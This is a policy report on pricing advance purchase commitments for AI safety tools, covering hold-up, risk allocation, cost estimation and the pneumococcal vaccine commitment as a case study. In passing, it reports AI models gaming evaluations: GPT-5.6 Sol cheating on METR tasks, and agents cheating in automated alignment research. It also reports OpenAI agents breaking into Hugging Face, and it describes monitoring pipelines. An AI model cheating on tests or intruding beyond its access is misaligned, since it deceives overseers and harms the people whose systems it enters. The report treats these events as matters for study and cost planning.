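# Pricing structures for committed purchases of AI safety tools

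## What the price terms of an advance purchase must settle

An advance purchase is a binding promise to pay for a product that does not yet exist. Its best-known form is the advance market commitment (AMC), in which a government or charity promises to buy or subsidise a product if it meets a stated specification. Buyers have made such promises for vaccines and for the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. They could also make them for AI safety tools, meaning software or hardware for testing, monitoring or restricting AI systems, such as a program that audits a model for hidden objectives or a device that limits what a data centre can run. The buyer is whoever commits to pay, and need not be the tool's user. The developer is whoever builds and supplies the tool, as distinct from the AI company whose model it checks.

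A funder that gives a grant chooses a team and pays for inputs such as salaries and computing, whether or not the work succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project, whose total funding reached £27 million when it took on its first projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A funder can instead name a result and pay whoever delivers it. Economists call grants push funding and payment for results pull funding. In an August 2026 blog post, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, recommended pull funding when the funder knows what it needs but not who is best placed to make it.

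The drawback is that the developer has to cover its own costs until the result arrives. AISI had a mild form of this problem with its Challenge Fund, another grant scheme, which at first paid at the end of a project. After feedback from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease their cash flow.

### Why a developer may wait for a promise

Companies may not build a useful safety tool without a purchase commitment. CGD gives four reasons why markets supply too little innovation, and all of them plausibly apply here. First, much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter for the German research centre ZEW, argues that AI companies capture much of the value of more capable models but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails, so a tool that prevents such failures is worth less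 to an AI company than to the public. Second, rivals can copy an innovation, and a published audit method is easy to copy. Third, a few large customers can bargain the price down until it no longer repays the cost of invention. Fourth, political pressure can hold prices down, especially in a crisis.

The gap between what a product is worth to the world and what buyers pay for it can be very large. CGD cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. No one knows how large the gap is for an AI safety tool.

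Some tools may not need an advance purchase commitment. Tomei, Jain and Franklin point out in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that uncertainty about AI risk already deters large companies from adopting AI, and they expect insurers, auditors, investors and procurement departments to pay for ways to reduce it. A tool that helps a bank decide whether to trust a chatbot probably has ordinary customers. An advance purchase is easier to justify for a tool that only a few AI companies could use and that mostly benefits people outside those companies.

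### Hold-up

Price terms can fix the bargaining problem more directly than the others. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it occurs when the buyer pushes the price down after the developer has spent money it cannot recover.

Suppose a developer can build an audit tool for $8 million. Each audit then costs $20,000 to run and is worth $120,000 to the only buyer, who wants 100 of them. The project is worth doing because the audits are worth $10 million more than they cost to run, which exceeds the cost of building the tool. But if the two sides negotiate only after the tool is finished and split that $10 million equally, the developer collects $5 million over its running costs and loses $3 million overall. The developer cannot credibly threaten to reject this deal, because the $8 million is already spent and the deal recovers part of it. A developer who expects this outcome will not build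 the tool. If the buyer had committed beforehand to pay $105,000 per audit, the developer would have made $500,000 and the buyer would have gained $1.5 million.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the same problem formally. A firm pays for production capacity, then bargains with a donor over price and quantity. Either side can veto a deal, and the firm receives a share β, between 0 and 1, of the gains from trade. Let c be the cost of producing one dose, κ the cost of the capacity behind it, and D(p) the quantity the donor would want at price p. If the donor ran the firm itself, it would install capacity D(c + κ), but a separate firm with no advance commitment installs only D(c + κ/β). At β = ½, the firm acts as though capacity cost twice as much as it does, and because demand falls as price rises, it builds too little. Its capacity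 falls to zero as β approaches 0 and rises to the level the donor would install as β approaches 1.

Vaccine makers need factories, but the supplier of a software tool can mostly rent more computing. κ is therefore small for such a tool, and in the model a small κ leaves little capacity investment to hold up. The developer risks losing its development cost, which is the cost of creating the first working version and doesn't depend on how many uses it later sells. In the example above, the developer would need 80 per cent of the gains to recover that cost. An advance promise is therefore most useful before that money is spent, and much less useful to a team whose tool already works. A developer of data-centre hardware would risk both its capacity investment and its development cost.

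The promise to pay must be binding. Kremer and colleagues assume that the donor locks the subsidy in an escrow account, and note that if the donor could spend the money elsewhere, the basic form of advance market commitment (AMC) would give the firm no reason to invest more. The developer may also raise the price once the buyer depends on the tool, which is why some commitments fix the later price as well as the first.

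### Five risks

A price agreed before development starts also determines who loses money if things don't go as planned, which can happen in five ways.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Terms that leave it with the developer | Terms that move it to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Someone spends the money and no working tool results | Payment only for a tool that passes its test | Grants, or payments for early steps |
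| Development cost overrun | The first working version costs more than planned | A fixed total sum, or a fixed price per use | Reimbursement of actual costs |
| Unit cost | Each further use costs more than planned, for example because newer models take more computing to audit | A fixed price per use | A price that follows an index or actual costs |
| Demand | The tool works and sells in smaller quantities than expected | Payment per use with no minimum | A guaranteed quantity |
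| Delay | The tool works and arrives late | Payment on delivery, with a closing date | Payment before delivery, or extensions |

A buyer that moves risk to the developer still pays for it through a higher price on success. A pull funder pays nothing if nobody succeeds, as CGD stresses, but a developer that spends $8 million on a one-in-four chance of success needs to receive at least $32 million when it succeeds to break even on average. It will want more if it cannot afford to lose the $8 million.

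Demand risk is hard to allocate for AI safety tools because demand depends so much on policy. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord whose voluntary steps include having an outside party assess their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the document leaves open turning these steps into law. A legal duty could multiply the demand for audit tools, and a company that loses interest in a voluntary commitment could remove most of it. The tool's developer controls neither outcome, which is an argument for a guaranteed quantity. But a buyer that guarantees quantity also pays for a tool that passes its test and helps nobody. Kremer and colleagues therefore favour a small payment from the user, because the user can refuse a product that meets the specification but is of little use, and the subsidy then stops.

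Late delivery does more damage in this field than it usually does elsewhere. In the July 2026 forum post *AI safety prizes*, Delaney warned that a prize tied to a particular approach to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) could be much less relevant a year later, because the field changes direction so fast. A tool delivered two years late may meet its specification but be built for a kind of model that nobody uses any more.

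### Fixed prices, reimbursed costs and who knows them

Two standard kinds of contract differ in who bears cost overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed amount whatever the work costs. The developer keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun, so it has a strong reason to economise, and it asks for a margin to cover the uncertainty. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the developer's actual costs in the categories the contract allows, usually up to a set ceiling, and often adds a fee. The developer then needs no margin for overruns, but it has little reason to avoid them, and the buyer has to inspect its accounts. This contract works much like a grant because the buyer pays for effort.

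Neither kind settles who bears all five risks. If the buyer pays a fixed price per audit but commits to no minimum quantity, the developer bears the risk of low demand. If the buyer pays a fixed price for a year's research whatever the researchers find, the buyer bears the risk that the research fails.

A fixed price is hard for the buyer to set because the developer usually knows more about cost. The developer knows which engineers it can hire, how much computing its last project used, and which approaches it has already tried that failed. It also gains by overstating its costs. The buyer would like to know the developer's reservation price, the lowest price at which it will take part. This can exceed the cost of production because the same engineers could earn money elsewhere.

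Suppose the tool is worth $13 million to the buyer, and the lowest price the developer will accept is equally likely to be $6 million or $10 million. An offer of $10 million always succeeds and leaves the buyer $3 million ahead. An offer of $6 million succeeds half the time and leaves the buyer $3.5 million ahead on average. A buyer that considers only its own budget therefore offers $6 million, and half the time it gets no tool, even though the tool is worth more to it than the $10 million the developer would have accepted. If the buyer offers $10 million instead, a developer that would have accepted $6 million receives an extra $4 million, which economists call an information rent.

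Rehse and Valet describe a survey meant to get developers to state honestly the smallest reward that would make them compete. The organiser asks a random sample of registered developers for this figure and for the price they would pay for advanced graphics processors, on the theory that developers with costlier plans value processors more. The organiser then offers each respondent processors at the price named by someone whose stated minimum reward was similar. A developer that overstates its minimum is matched with developers who value processors highly, so the price it is offered is higher than it would like. Rehse and Valet concede that respondents may misunderstand the scheme or collude. Even without these problems, the loss on a batch of processors may not deter a developer that expects its answer to affect a reward of many millions.

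Kremer and colleagues note that a firm may have less private information about its production costs early in a product's life, so a donor that commits early may pay a smaller information rent. But committing early doesn't make the price more accurate, because the developer doesn't know its costs well either. The earlier the two sides sign, the harder it is for them to specify what the product must do.

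### Three structures

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment launched in 2009 used a subsidised first price followed by a lower one. In this structure, the buyer sets aside a fixed fund. Each time a user buys the tool, the developer receives the ordinary price plus a subsidy, or top-up, from the fund. When the fund runs out, the developer must keep supplying the tool at a lower tail price. The top-ups go towards development cost, so the tail price has to cover little more than unit cost, the cost of supplying one more use. In the plain version of this design, the developer receives no top-up until someone buys, so it bears the risk of low demand.

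A falling price schedule is part of an offtake agreement, a contract to buy a set quantity of future output at agreed prices if and when the developer delivers it. Some of the carbon removal purchases by Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe, are offtake agreements. The schedule sets a higher price for early units than for later ones because unit cost is expected to fall with practice. Under a take-and-pay clause, the buyer must accept and pay for units that meet the specification but owes nothing for undelivered ones. The buyer therefore bears the demand risk up to the agreed quantity. The developer bears the risk that it will fail to deliver or that its costs will fall more slowly than the scheduled prices.

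Milestone payments, common in drug development, are fixed sums the buyer pays when the developer shows it has completed a defined step. For an audit tool, the steps might be a working prototype and then a blind test in which the tool finds planted flaws at an agreed rate. The developer receives money before the tool is finished, and the buyer loses the early payments if the later steps fail. Milestone payments do not set a price for using the finished tool, so unless the contract fixes that price separately, hold-up can return once the tool is finished.

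### How far the idea has got for AI safety

As of October 2026, there appears to be no signed advance purchase of an AI safety tool with published prices. Most proposals so far are for prizes.

Rehse and Valet's proposal is the most detailed. The European Union would define milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy when the user asks for it, and the first developer to reach each one would receive a reward set in advance. Teams of testers would try to make the model misbehave, and other measures would check that it remained useful, because a model that produced nothing would be safe but useless. Rehse and Valet don't say how large the rewards should be. The rewards would also go to the developers of safer models, whereas an advance purchase of a tool would pay a separate supplier.

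Delaney's proposal is closer to a purchase. He suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict data centres to running already-trained models. He thinks hardware suits such a contract because an engineer can specify it in detail, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Monitoring tools are harder to specify than hardware but easier than a solution to alignment. A buyer could ask for a weak model that flags a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a maximum computing budget. Other forum writers have suggested top-ups for audit tools and a commitment for "AI safety credits", but they give no terms for either.

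*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes spending a few million dollars on defining outcomes and then committing billions to prizes for achieving them. The essay warns about vague criteria. In an earlier contest, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large prizes, changed the rules midway and then withheld the grand prize, although several teams had met the objective standard it had given them. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also prefers prizes. In August 2026 it recommended philanthropically funded competitions for technology to verify what AI developers are doing.

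Established designers of pull funding have so far worked on problems other than AI safety. In an August 2026 post for donors whose fortunes come from AI, CGD presents seven mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion in total, from water sensors to antiviral drugs, but none for AI safety. CGD attributes the general scarcity of advance market commitments to their cost, the time they take to design and the shortage of institutions able to run them.

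The closest real commitment in AI is for chips. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a £150 million advance market commitment (AMC) to buy new kinds of inference chips, which run trained models. The announcement gave a general requirement that the hardware outperform the current state of the art, but no price per chip.

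## Estimating the costs of a tool that does not exist

A buyer needs some idea of what a tool will cost before it can offer a price. If nobody has built the tool, the buyer can at best arrive at a range by combining separate estimates of the parts.

An AI safety tool has three main costs: the development cost D, the unit cost U (mostly computing and expert time), and the upkeep R, which is the cost of adapting the tool each time a new AI model appears. If the tool is used n times and m new models appear during the contract, the total cost is D + nU + mR.

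A vaccine maker has to pay for production capacity as well as research, and a company that takes carbon dioxide out of the air spends heavily on every ton. By contrast, one more use of a software tool may cost little compared with building it, so the tool's average cost depends heavily on how often people use it. The hypothetical audit tool described earlier cost $8 million to build and $20,000 per audit to run. Its average cost is $340,000 per audit over 25 audits, $100,000 over 100 audits and $40,000 over 400. If a developer quotes a single cost per audit, the buyer should ask how many audits it assumed.

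Upkeep is the hardest of the three to estimate. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same from year to year, but the models that a safety tool examines keep changing, and AI companies decide how often. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an existing set of software tasks. The tasks measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. R&D World reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so a test that had worked on earlier models no longer gave a usable estimate.

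Even modest upkeep can change whether a project is worth doing. In the earlier example, 100 audits were worth $2 million more than it cost to build the tool and run them. If upkeep cost $200,000 for each of ten new models, that surplus would disappear.

### What testing and monitoring cost now

Published prices for safety audits of advanced models are scarce, so a buyer has to start from related work. Most of the available figures cover only API fees, the charges for using a company's model over the internet. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent (a model that acts over many steps) through eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, depending on the benchmark and the model.

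Costs vary widely between models even when the tasks are identical. In *Video2World* (2026), another test of coding agents, the two most expensive models cost about $14 per task, while the cheapest class of models averaged less than $2. A developer that budgets for a cheap model and later needs the best one could see its computing bill rise sevenfold.

Open-ended investigations cost far more than benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated. The researchers used an estimated $400,000 of API credits, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026). The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and that the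 work took six days instead of the planned two.

Figures for audits that rely more on people are older and vaguer. A report by NTIA, a US government agency, cites a business group's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for an audit of an AI system. It also cites a certification group that considered the costs modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

Monitoring costs usually appear as a percentage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) it monitors, though the share varies substantially between workloads. A buyer can't turn this percentage into dollars because OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*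 points out. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of 10 to 15 per cent of an organisation's model budget for running evaluations.

### Which way computing costs will move

A contract signed in 2026 may pay for audits in 2028, so the buyer also has to estimate how computing costs will change. Some of the best recent evidence suggests they will rise, and some suggests they will fall.

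*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. The estimate multiplies the lowest available prices for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to eighteen per year, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. For example, if token prices fall tenfold while the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the cost of running the best model rises tenfold.

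These estimates are imprecise. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the central estimate is a 5.3-fold annual fall in price, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices may have risen. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. The evidence for rising frontier costs comes from only five to seven models per benchmark.

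Which trend matters more depends on how the safety tool works. An audit runs the model being examined and often a second model that examines it. The examined model is usually new, so the cost of running it follows the rising trend. The examining model may get cheaper to run if a fixed level of ability is enough, as it might be when a weak model screens a stronger model's actions. If the examining model has to improve along with the model it examines, both costs may rise.

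Suppose the $20,000 audit consists of $5,000 of computing and 100 hours of expert time at $150 an hour. The table applies one year of each trend to the computing and leaves the expert time unchanged.

| Change in computing cost | Computing per audit | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold | $500 | $15,500 |
| Falls fivefold | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Rises threefold | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Rises eighteenfold | $90,000 | $105,000 |

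Cheaper computing can save at most $5,000 per audit, because the experts still have to be paid, but there is no limit on how much more expensive computing could add. In the worst case in the table, the unit cost equals the $105,000 per audit that the buyer promised in the earlier example, which leaves nothing towards the $8 million development cost.

A developer can avoid part of this increase by running fewer tests or using a cheaper model, but the audit then becomes less thorough. A buyer that fixes the price without specifying how thorough the audit must be may therefore get a weaker product.

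### Choosing the unit of sale

The buyer must also decide what each payment covers. The same tool could be sold by the audit, by the system it protects, by the volume of output it checks, or for a flat fee.

| Unit of sale | What one payment covers | Main cost uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | One examination of one model | How much computing and expert time the next model needs |
| One deployed system | All checks on one AI product for a year, say | How heavily people use the product and how often its maker changes the model |
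| A volume of monitored output | Screening of, say, a billion tokens | How much of the output needs closer investigation |
| A flat licence | Any amount of use during a fixed period | How much the buyer uses the tool and how many new models it must handle |

An audit is not a standard product, so payment per audit is less simple than it seems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving greater confidence in the findings. It also argues that an audit should cover a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its public models. A contract for "100 audits" therefore needs to state the level of assurance, what the auditor may inspect and a minimum amount of testing.

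Payment per deployed system suits a buyer that wants continuous protection and a predictable budget, but it requires the tool's developer to estimate how much each system will be used. A chatbot for one bank and a coding agent with millions of users each count as one system, yet the cost of monitoring them could differ enormously. Setting prices by size band would narrow the range of costs that each price has to cover. The developer would still bear the risk that costs change if the AI company replaces the underlying model mid-year.

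A price per volume of output follows usage more closely, but the cost of checking a given volume can still vary. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, detectors that use little computing examine every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. Suppose the detectors use 2 per cent as much compute as the inference they monitor, and a full investigation uses six times the compute behind the activity it examines. If 3 per cent of activity goes to investigation, the total overhead is 2 + (3 × 6) = 20 per cent of inference compute. If a new model behaves more suspiciously and that share doubles, the overhead rises to 38 per cent with no change in volume.

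False alarms also use staff time. When OpenAI's system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The user of a poor monitor therefore bears costs that the developer's price for screening a billion tokens does not include.

A flat licence works best when the user runs the software on its own computers and pays for the computing. The developer then has little unit cost to estimate and is mainly uncertain about upkeep. If the developer runs the software itself, a flat licence gives the user no reason to limit its use, so the developer may need to cap usage. In either case, the licence should state whether the fee covers new models. Otherwise, a tool that stops working after the next model release could still meet the terms of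 the contract.

### What automated research does to development cost

Salaries probably make up most of the cost of developing a software tool. Ten people working 2,000 hours a year for two years at $150 an hour would cost $6 million. Published computing bills for comparable research projects are much smaller. Developing *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in API fees, and the experiments for *Evo-Harness* (2026), a system that helps agents improve their own skills, cost about $100,000. Neither project built a safety tool, and neither figure includes salaries. But the figures suggest that development costs will fall substantially only if AI can replace some of the experts' time.

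There is now some evidence that AI agents can find training methods that reduce known faults in small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method it proposed, an agent trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 data-centre processor and received a score from a separate evaluator.

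The best methods reduced all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score.

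Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would add about 75 hours of processor time, or $300 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. These figures exclude the evaluations, the initial literature review and the salaries of the people who built the system.

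Costs varied considerably between studies. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an earlier experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), a secondary source, puts the total cost at $18,000 for nine agents over five days. It also gives a rate of about $22 per agent-hour, more than five times the later figure, though the two may not cover the same expenses.

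A buyer should not apply the ratio of $4 to $150 to the whole development cost, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' study already had a good way to measure success. People had chosen and validated the benchmarks and set rules against cheating. The study's limitations apply directly to safety tools. Its results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and benchmarks need more work as models improve. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each attempt slower and more expensive. An audit tool for hidden objectives could have all of these problems.

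Suppose $3 million of the $8 million development cost goes on searching for a method that works, and automation cuts that $3 million by 90 per cent. Development cost then falls to $5.3 million, a large saving but much smaller than one would expect from the difference in hourly rates. For some simpler tools, automation could remove nearly all of the cost. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an open-source agent that reduces faults such as sycophancy with little human work. Before committing millions to a tool, a buyer should check whether an equivalent is already available for free.

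Automating the search for methods also makes the buyer's acceptance test more expensive. A developer that can try 150 methods in two days can find one that passes a weak test without solving the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues found that agents trained against only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalised. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including training data that copied the format of a benchmark. The buyer therefore needs several tests, including at least one the developer never sees, and the cost of these tests offsets part of the developer's savings from automation.

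### Narrowing the range before signing

The table gives low and high estimates for the hypothetical tool. The low column assumes that automated research works well and computing gets cheaper. The high column assumes that development costs twice as much as planned and that computing prices follow the fastest rise in the earlier table. The upkeep figures, $50,000 per new model in the low column and $500,000 in the high column, are guesses.

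| Cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $5 million | $16 million |
| 100 audits | $1.6 million | $10.5 million |
| Upkeep for ten new models | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $7.1 million | $31.5 million |

The audits are worth $12 million to the buyer, so the project is a bargain at the low end of the cost range and a serious mistake at the high end. Adding up three high estimates would exaggerate the risk if the costs varied independently, because all three are unlikely to be high at once. But the costs may well move together, since a generation of models that is harder to examine would raise both the computing per audit and the upkeep.

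A budget can't replace a cost estimate. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their AI capital spending, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. These contributions depend on how much the companies spend on AI, and an assessment may cost more or less than they provide.

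**Paid pilots.** The buyer can pay one or more developers to audit a few existing models with a prototype, which gives direct evidence on unit cost. If the developers record tokens and staff hours as well as dollars, the buyer can recalculate the cost when token prices change. Auditing both an older and a newer model also gives a first indication of how fast the cost grows.

Buyers learn less from pilots about development cost, because a rough prototype may be far from a reliable tool, and they learn almost nothing about models that don't exist yet. Pilots can also distort the costs they measure. A developer that expects the pilot to determine its later price has a reason to run up costs, while one competing for the contract may assign its best people and make the work look cheap. Three pilots at $100,000 each would cost a fifth of the $1.5 million the buyer stood to gain in the earlier example,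 so they are worth paying for only if the results could change the offer or stop the purchase.

If several developers can build the tool, the buyer can ask them for competing bids. Competition makes it harder for developers to inflate costs, and a wide spread between bids is a sign that they understand the job differently. To make the bids comparable, the buyer can require every developer to use the same dated list of computing prices. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, uses a frozen price list for this reason.

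The lowest bid may come from the developer that most underestimated its costs, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Suppose three developers would each need $8 million, but each one's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 million and $12 million. If they bid their estimates, the lowest bid will average $6 million, leaving the winner $2 million short on average. The winner may then abandon the work or ask for more money. Paying the winner the second-lowest bid would bring the average payment back to $8 million if the developers still bid their estimates, but experienced developers would already have raised their bids to protect themselves. The method also needs enough bidders, and Koivula and Tlaie note that many organisations able to assess AI models are small.

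**Disclosure of cost models.** The buyer can ask for the developer's own calculation, with its assumptions about salaries, hours, tokens, computing prices and the work each new model will require. Of the three methods, only this one directly addresses upkeep, and it lets the buyer see which assumption matters most. But a developer can still overstate its costs, and an honest developer may not know them well.

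Free computing makes this problem worse. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen credentials and used about $600,000 worth of its API credits over three weeks without METR noticing. An AI company had given METR the credits free, and METR explained that its staff were used to running evaluations that use many tokens. OpenAI also supplied free credits for the Hugging Face investigation. A developer that relies on such gifts could quote a price that omits one of its largest costs, and it would depend on the company it is supposed to check. The buyer should therefore ask for a quote that counts all computing at list price, including any the developer expects to get free.

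Disclosure also weakens the developer's bargaining position. A buyer that knows the exact unit cost knows how far it can push the price down later, which is the hold-up problem the advance commitment was meant to solve. The developer could give its figures to an independent accountant who reports only a range, but then the buyer could not recalculate the cost when computing prices change.

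## Setting a subsidised first price and a lower later price

The designers of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment had to set a price with little idea of what the vaccine cost to make. Their consultants' estimates ran from under $1 to more than $3.25 a dose, and estimates of the investment each manufacturer would need ran from $50 million to $400 million. These figures come from *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation by the consulting firm Dalberg for Gavi, which funds vaccines for low-income countries. The designers decided that the top-up would help repay the investment in factories and the tail price would cover the cost of making each dose.

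Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. At the time, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on sale. The manufacturers GSK and Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought) had vaccines in late-stage trials that also covered the strains common in poor countries, so the commitment was mainly a way to get factories built. This mattered because poor countries had waited up to twenty years for some earlier vaccines.

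### How one contract worked

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the programme, which opened in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all belonged to the expert group that helped design the programme, describe its terms in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Each manufacturer signed a ten-year supply contract with a tail price of no more than $3.50 a dose. Forecasters expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a manufacturer that promised X million doses a year earned X/200 of the fund, paid as a top-up of $3.50 on each dose until its share ran out.

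GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, which records every contract up to June 2020, gives the terms. GSK promised 30 million doses a year, or 300 million over ten years, at a tail price of $3.50. Its share of the fund was 30/200, or 15 per cent, which came to $225 million. That was enough to top up about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 300 million.

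| Doses | Tail price | Top-up | GSK receives per dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 million | $3.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Remaining 236 million | $3.50 | none | $3.50 | $825 million |
| All 300 million | | | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The size of the top-up affected only how quickly GSK collected its $225 million. With a top-up of $1.75, the same money would have covered 129 million doses. Dalberg reports that this arrangement confused the public, who could easily mistake $7 for the price of the vaccine.

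The $1.5 billion fund paid the top-ups. Gavi's general budget paid most of the tail price, and the countries receiving the vaccine made a copayment of about $0.20 a dose. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' pledges to the fund by putting them on its own balance sheet.

### Who carried the demand risk

The donors were bound to pay the top-ups, but most of the doses had no guaranteed buyer. UNICEF, which purchased the vaccine for Gavi, guaranteed to buy 20 per cent of the contracted annual quantity in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. On a contract for 30 million doses a year, this came to 13.5 million of the 300 million doses. Dalberg puts this at about 6 per cent of the contract's present value (its value after discounting later payments). GSK and Pfizer said the guarantee was too small to affect their decisions.

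The manufacturers therefore carried nearly all the demand risk. If health ministries were slow to adopt the vaccine, GSK and Pfizer would have idle factories and the donors would keep their money. The manufacturers also carried a funding risk, because top-ups made up only 23 per cent of the present value of the first contracts and the rest depended on Gavi's ability to keep raising money. Until a pledging conference in June 2011, it was unclear whether Gavi could pay for the doses it had contracted. Even so, three of the four manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said the binding pledges had been important to their participation. Others told Dalberg that the pledges had put political pressure on donors to fund the rest.

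This may have been an inefficient way to divide the risk. Dalberg cites an argument by Snyder and colleagues that whoever has the most control over an uncertain outcome should insure the others against it. Gavi and its donors could help a country prepare a vaccination programme, while a manufacturer could do little to increase demand.

Gavi later took on more of the risk in exchange for a lower price. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to cut its tail price from $3.50 to $3.40, and then to $3.30 from 2014. In return, Gavi guaranteed the tail price on 80 per cent of the quantities contracted from 2013 to 2015. The cut also applied to the undelivered doses under Pfizer's first two contracts, which covered 480 million doses in total. At 20 cents a dose, the cut could have saved at most $96 million on those contracts, and somewhat less because some doses had already been delivered. The guarantee would cost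 Gavi nothing unless countries ordered less vaccine than expected, in which case Gavi would have to pay for doses they didn't want.

### Why the fund was tied to supply

The original plan for the commitment had no X/200 rule. Donors would have paid a fixed subsidy per dose until the fund ran out. The formal model by Kremer and colleagues, introduced earlier for the hold-up problem, shows why this would have done little to increase capacity.

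Suppose a donor puts $100 million in an escrow account that earns 5 per cent interest, and offers a single manufacturer $1 per dose until the money is gone. A factory that makes 20 million doses a year would empty the account in just under six years. A factory half that size would take about 14 years, but the money left in the account would earn interest in the meantime. In both cases the payments are worth $100 million today, so the manufacturer gains nothing from the subsidy by building the larger factory, except getting the money sooner.

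In the model's notation, let F be the fund, Q the manufacturer's capacity, β the manufacturer's share of the gains from bargaining, and π(Q) its profit without a commitment. With the subsidy, its profit is π(Q) + βF. Because βF doesn't depend on Q, the manufacturer chooses the same capacity as before, and the donor's $100 million raises only the manufacturer's profit.

The result is less extreme if the interest goes to a third party. The subsidy is then worth about $79 million to the smaller factory and $89 million to the larger one, so doubling capacity earns the manufacturer an extra $10 million. But most of the fund still doesn't pay for anything the donor wants.

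The expert group recommended tying the fund to supply. If the target is 20 million doses a year, a manufacturer that supplies 10 million can now claim only half the fund. The smaller factory earns $50 million in subsidy and the larger one $100 million. With a target of q̂ doses a year, the manufacturer's profit becomes π(Q) + βFQ/q̂, so it has a reason to expand until it reaches the target. It acts as though each dose cost rF/q̂ less, where r is the interest rate, or 25 cents less in this example.

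Kremer and colleagues show that the comparison also holds when several manufacturers compete, provided they would use all their capacity without a subsidy. But the model is a theoretical justification for advice the researchers had already given, and it doesn't test whether the rule worked. It also leaves out sales in rich countries, which real manufacturers had to consider.

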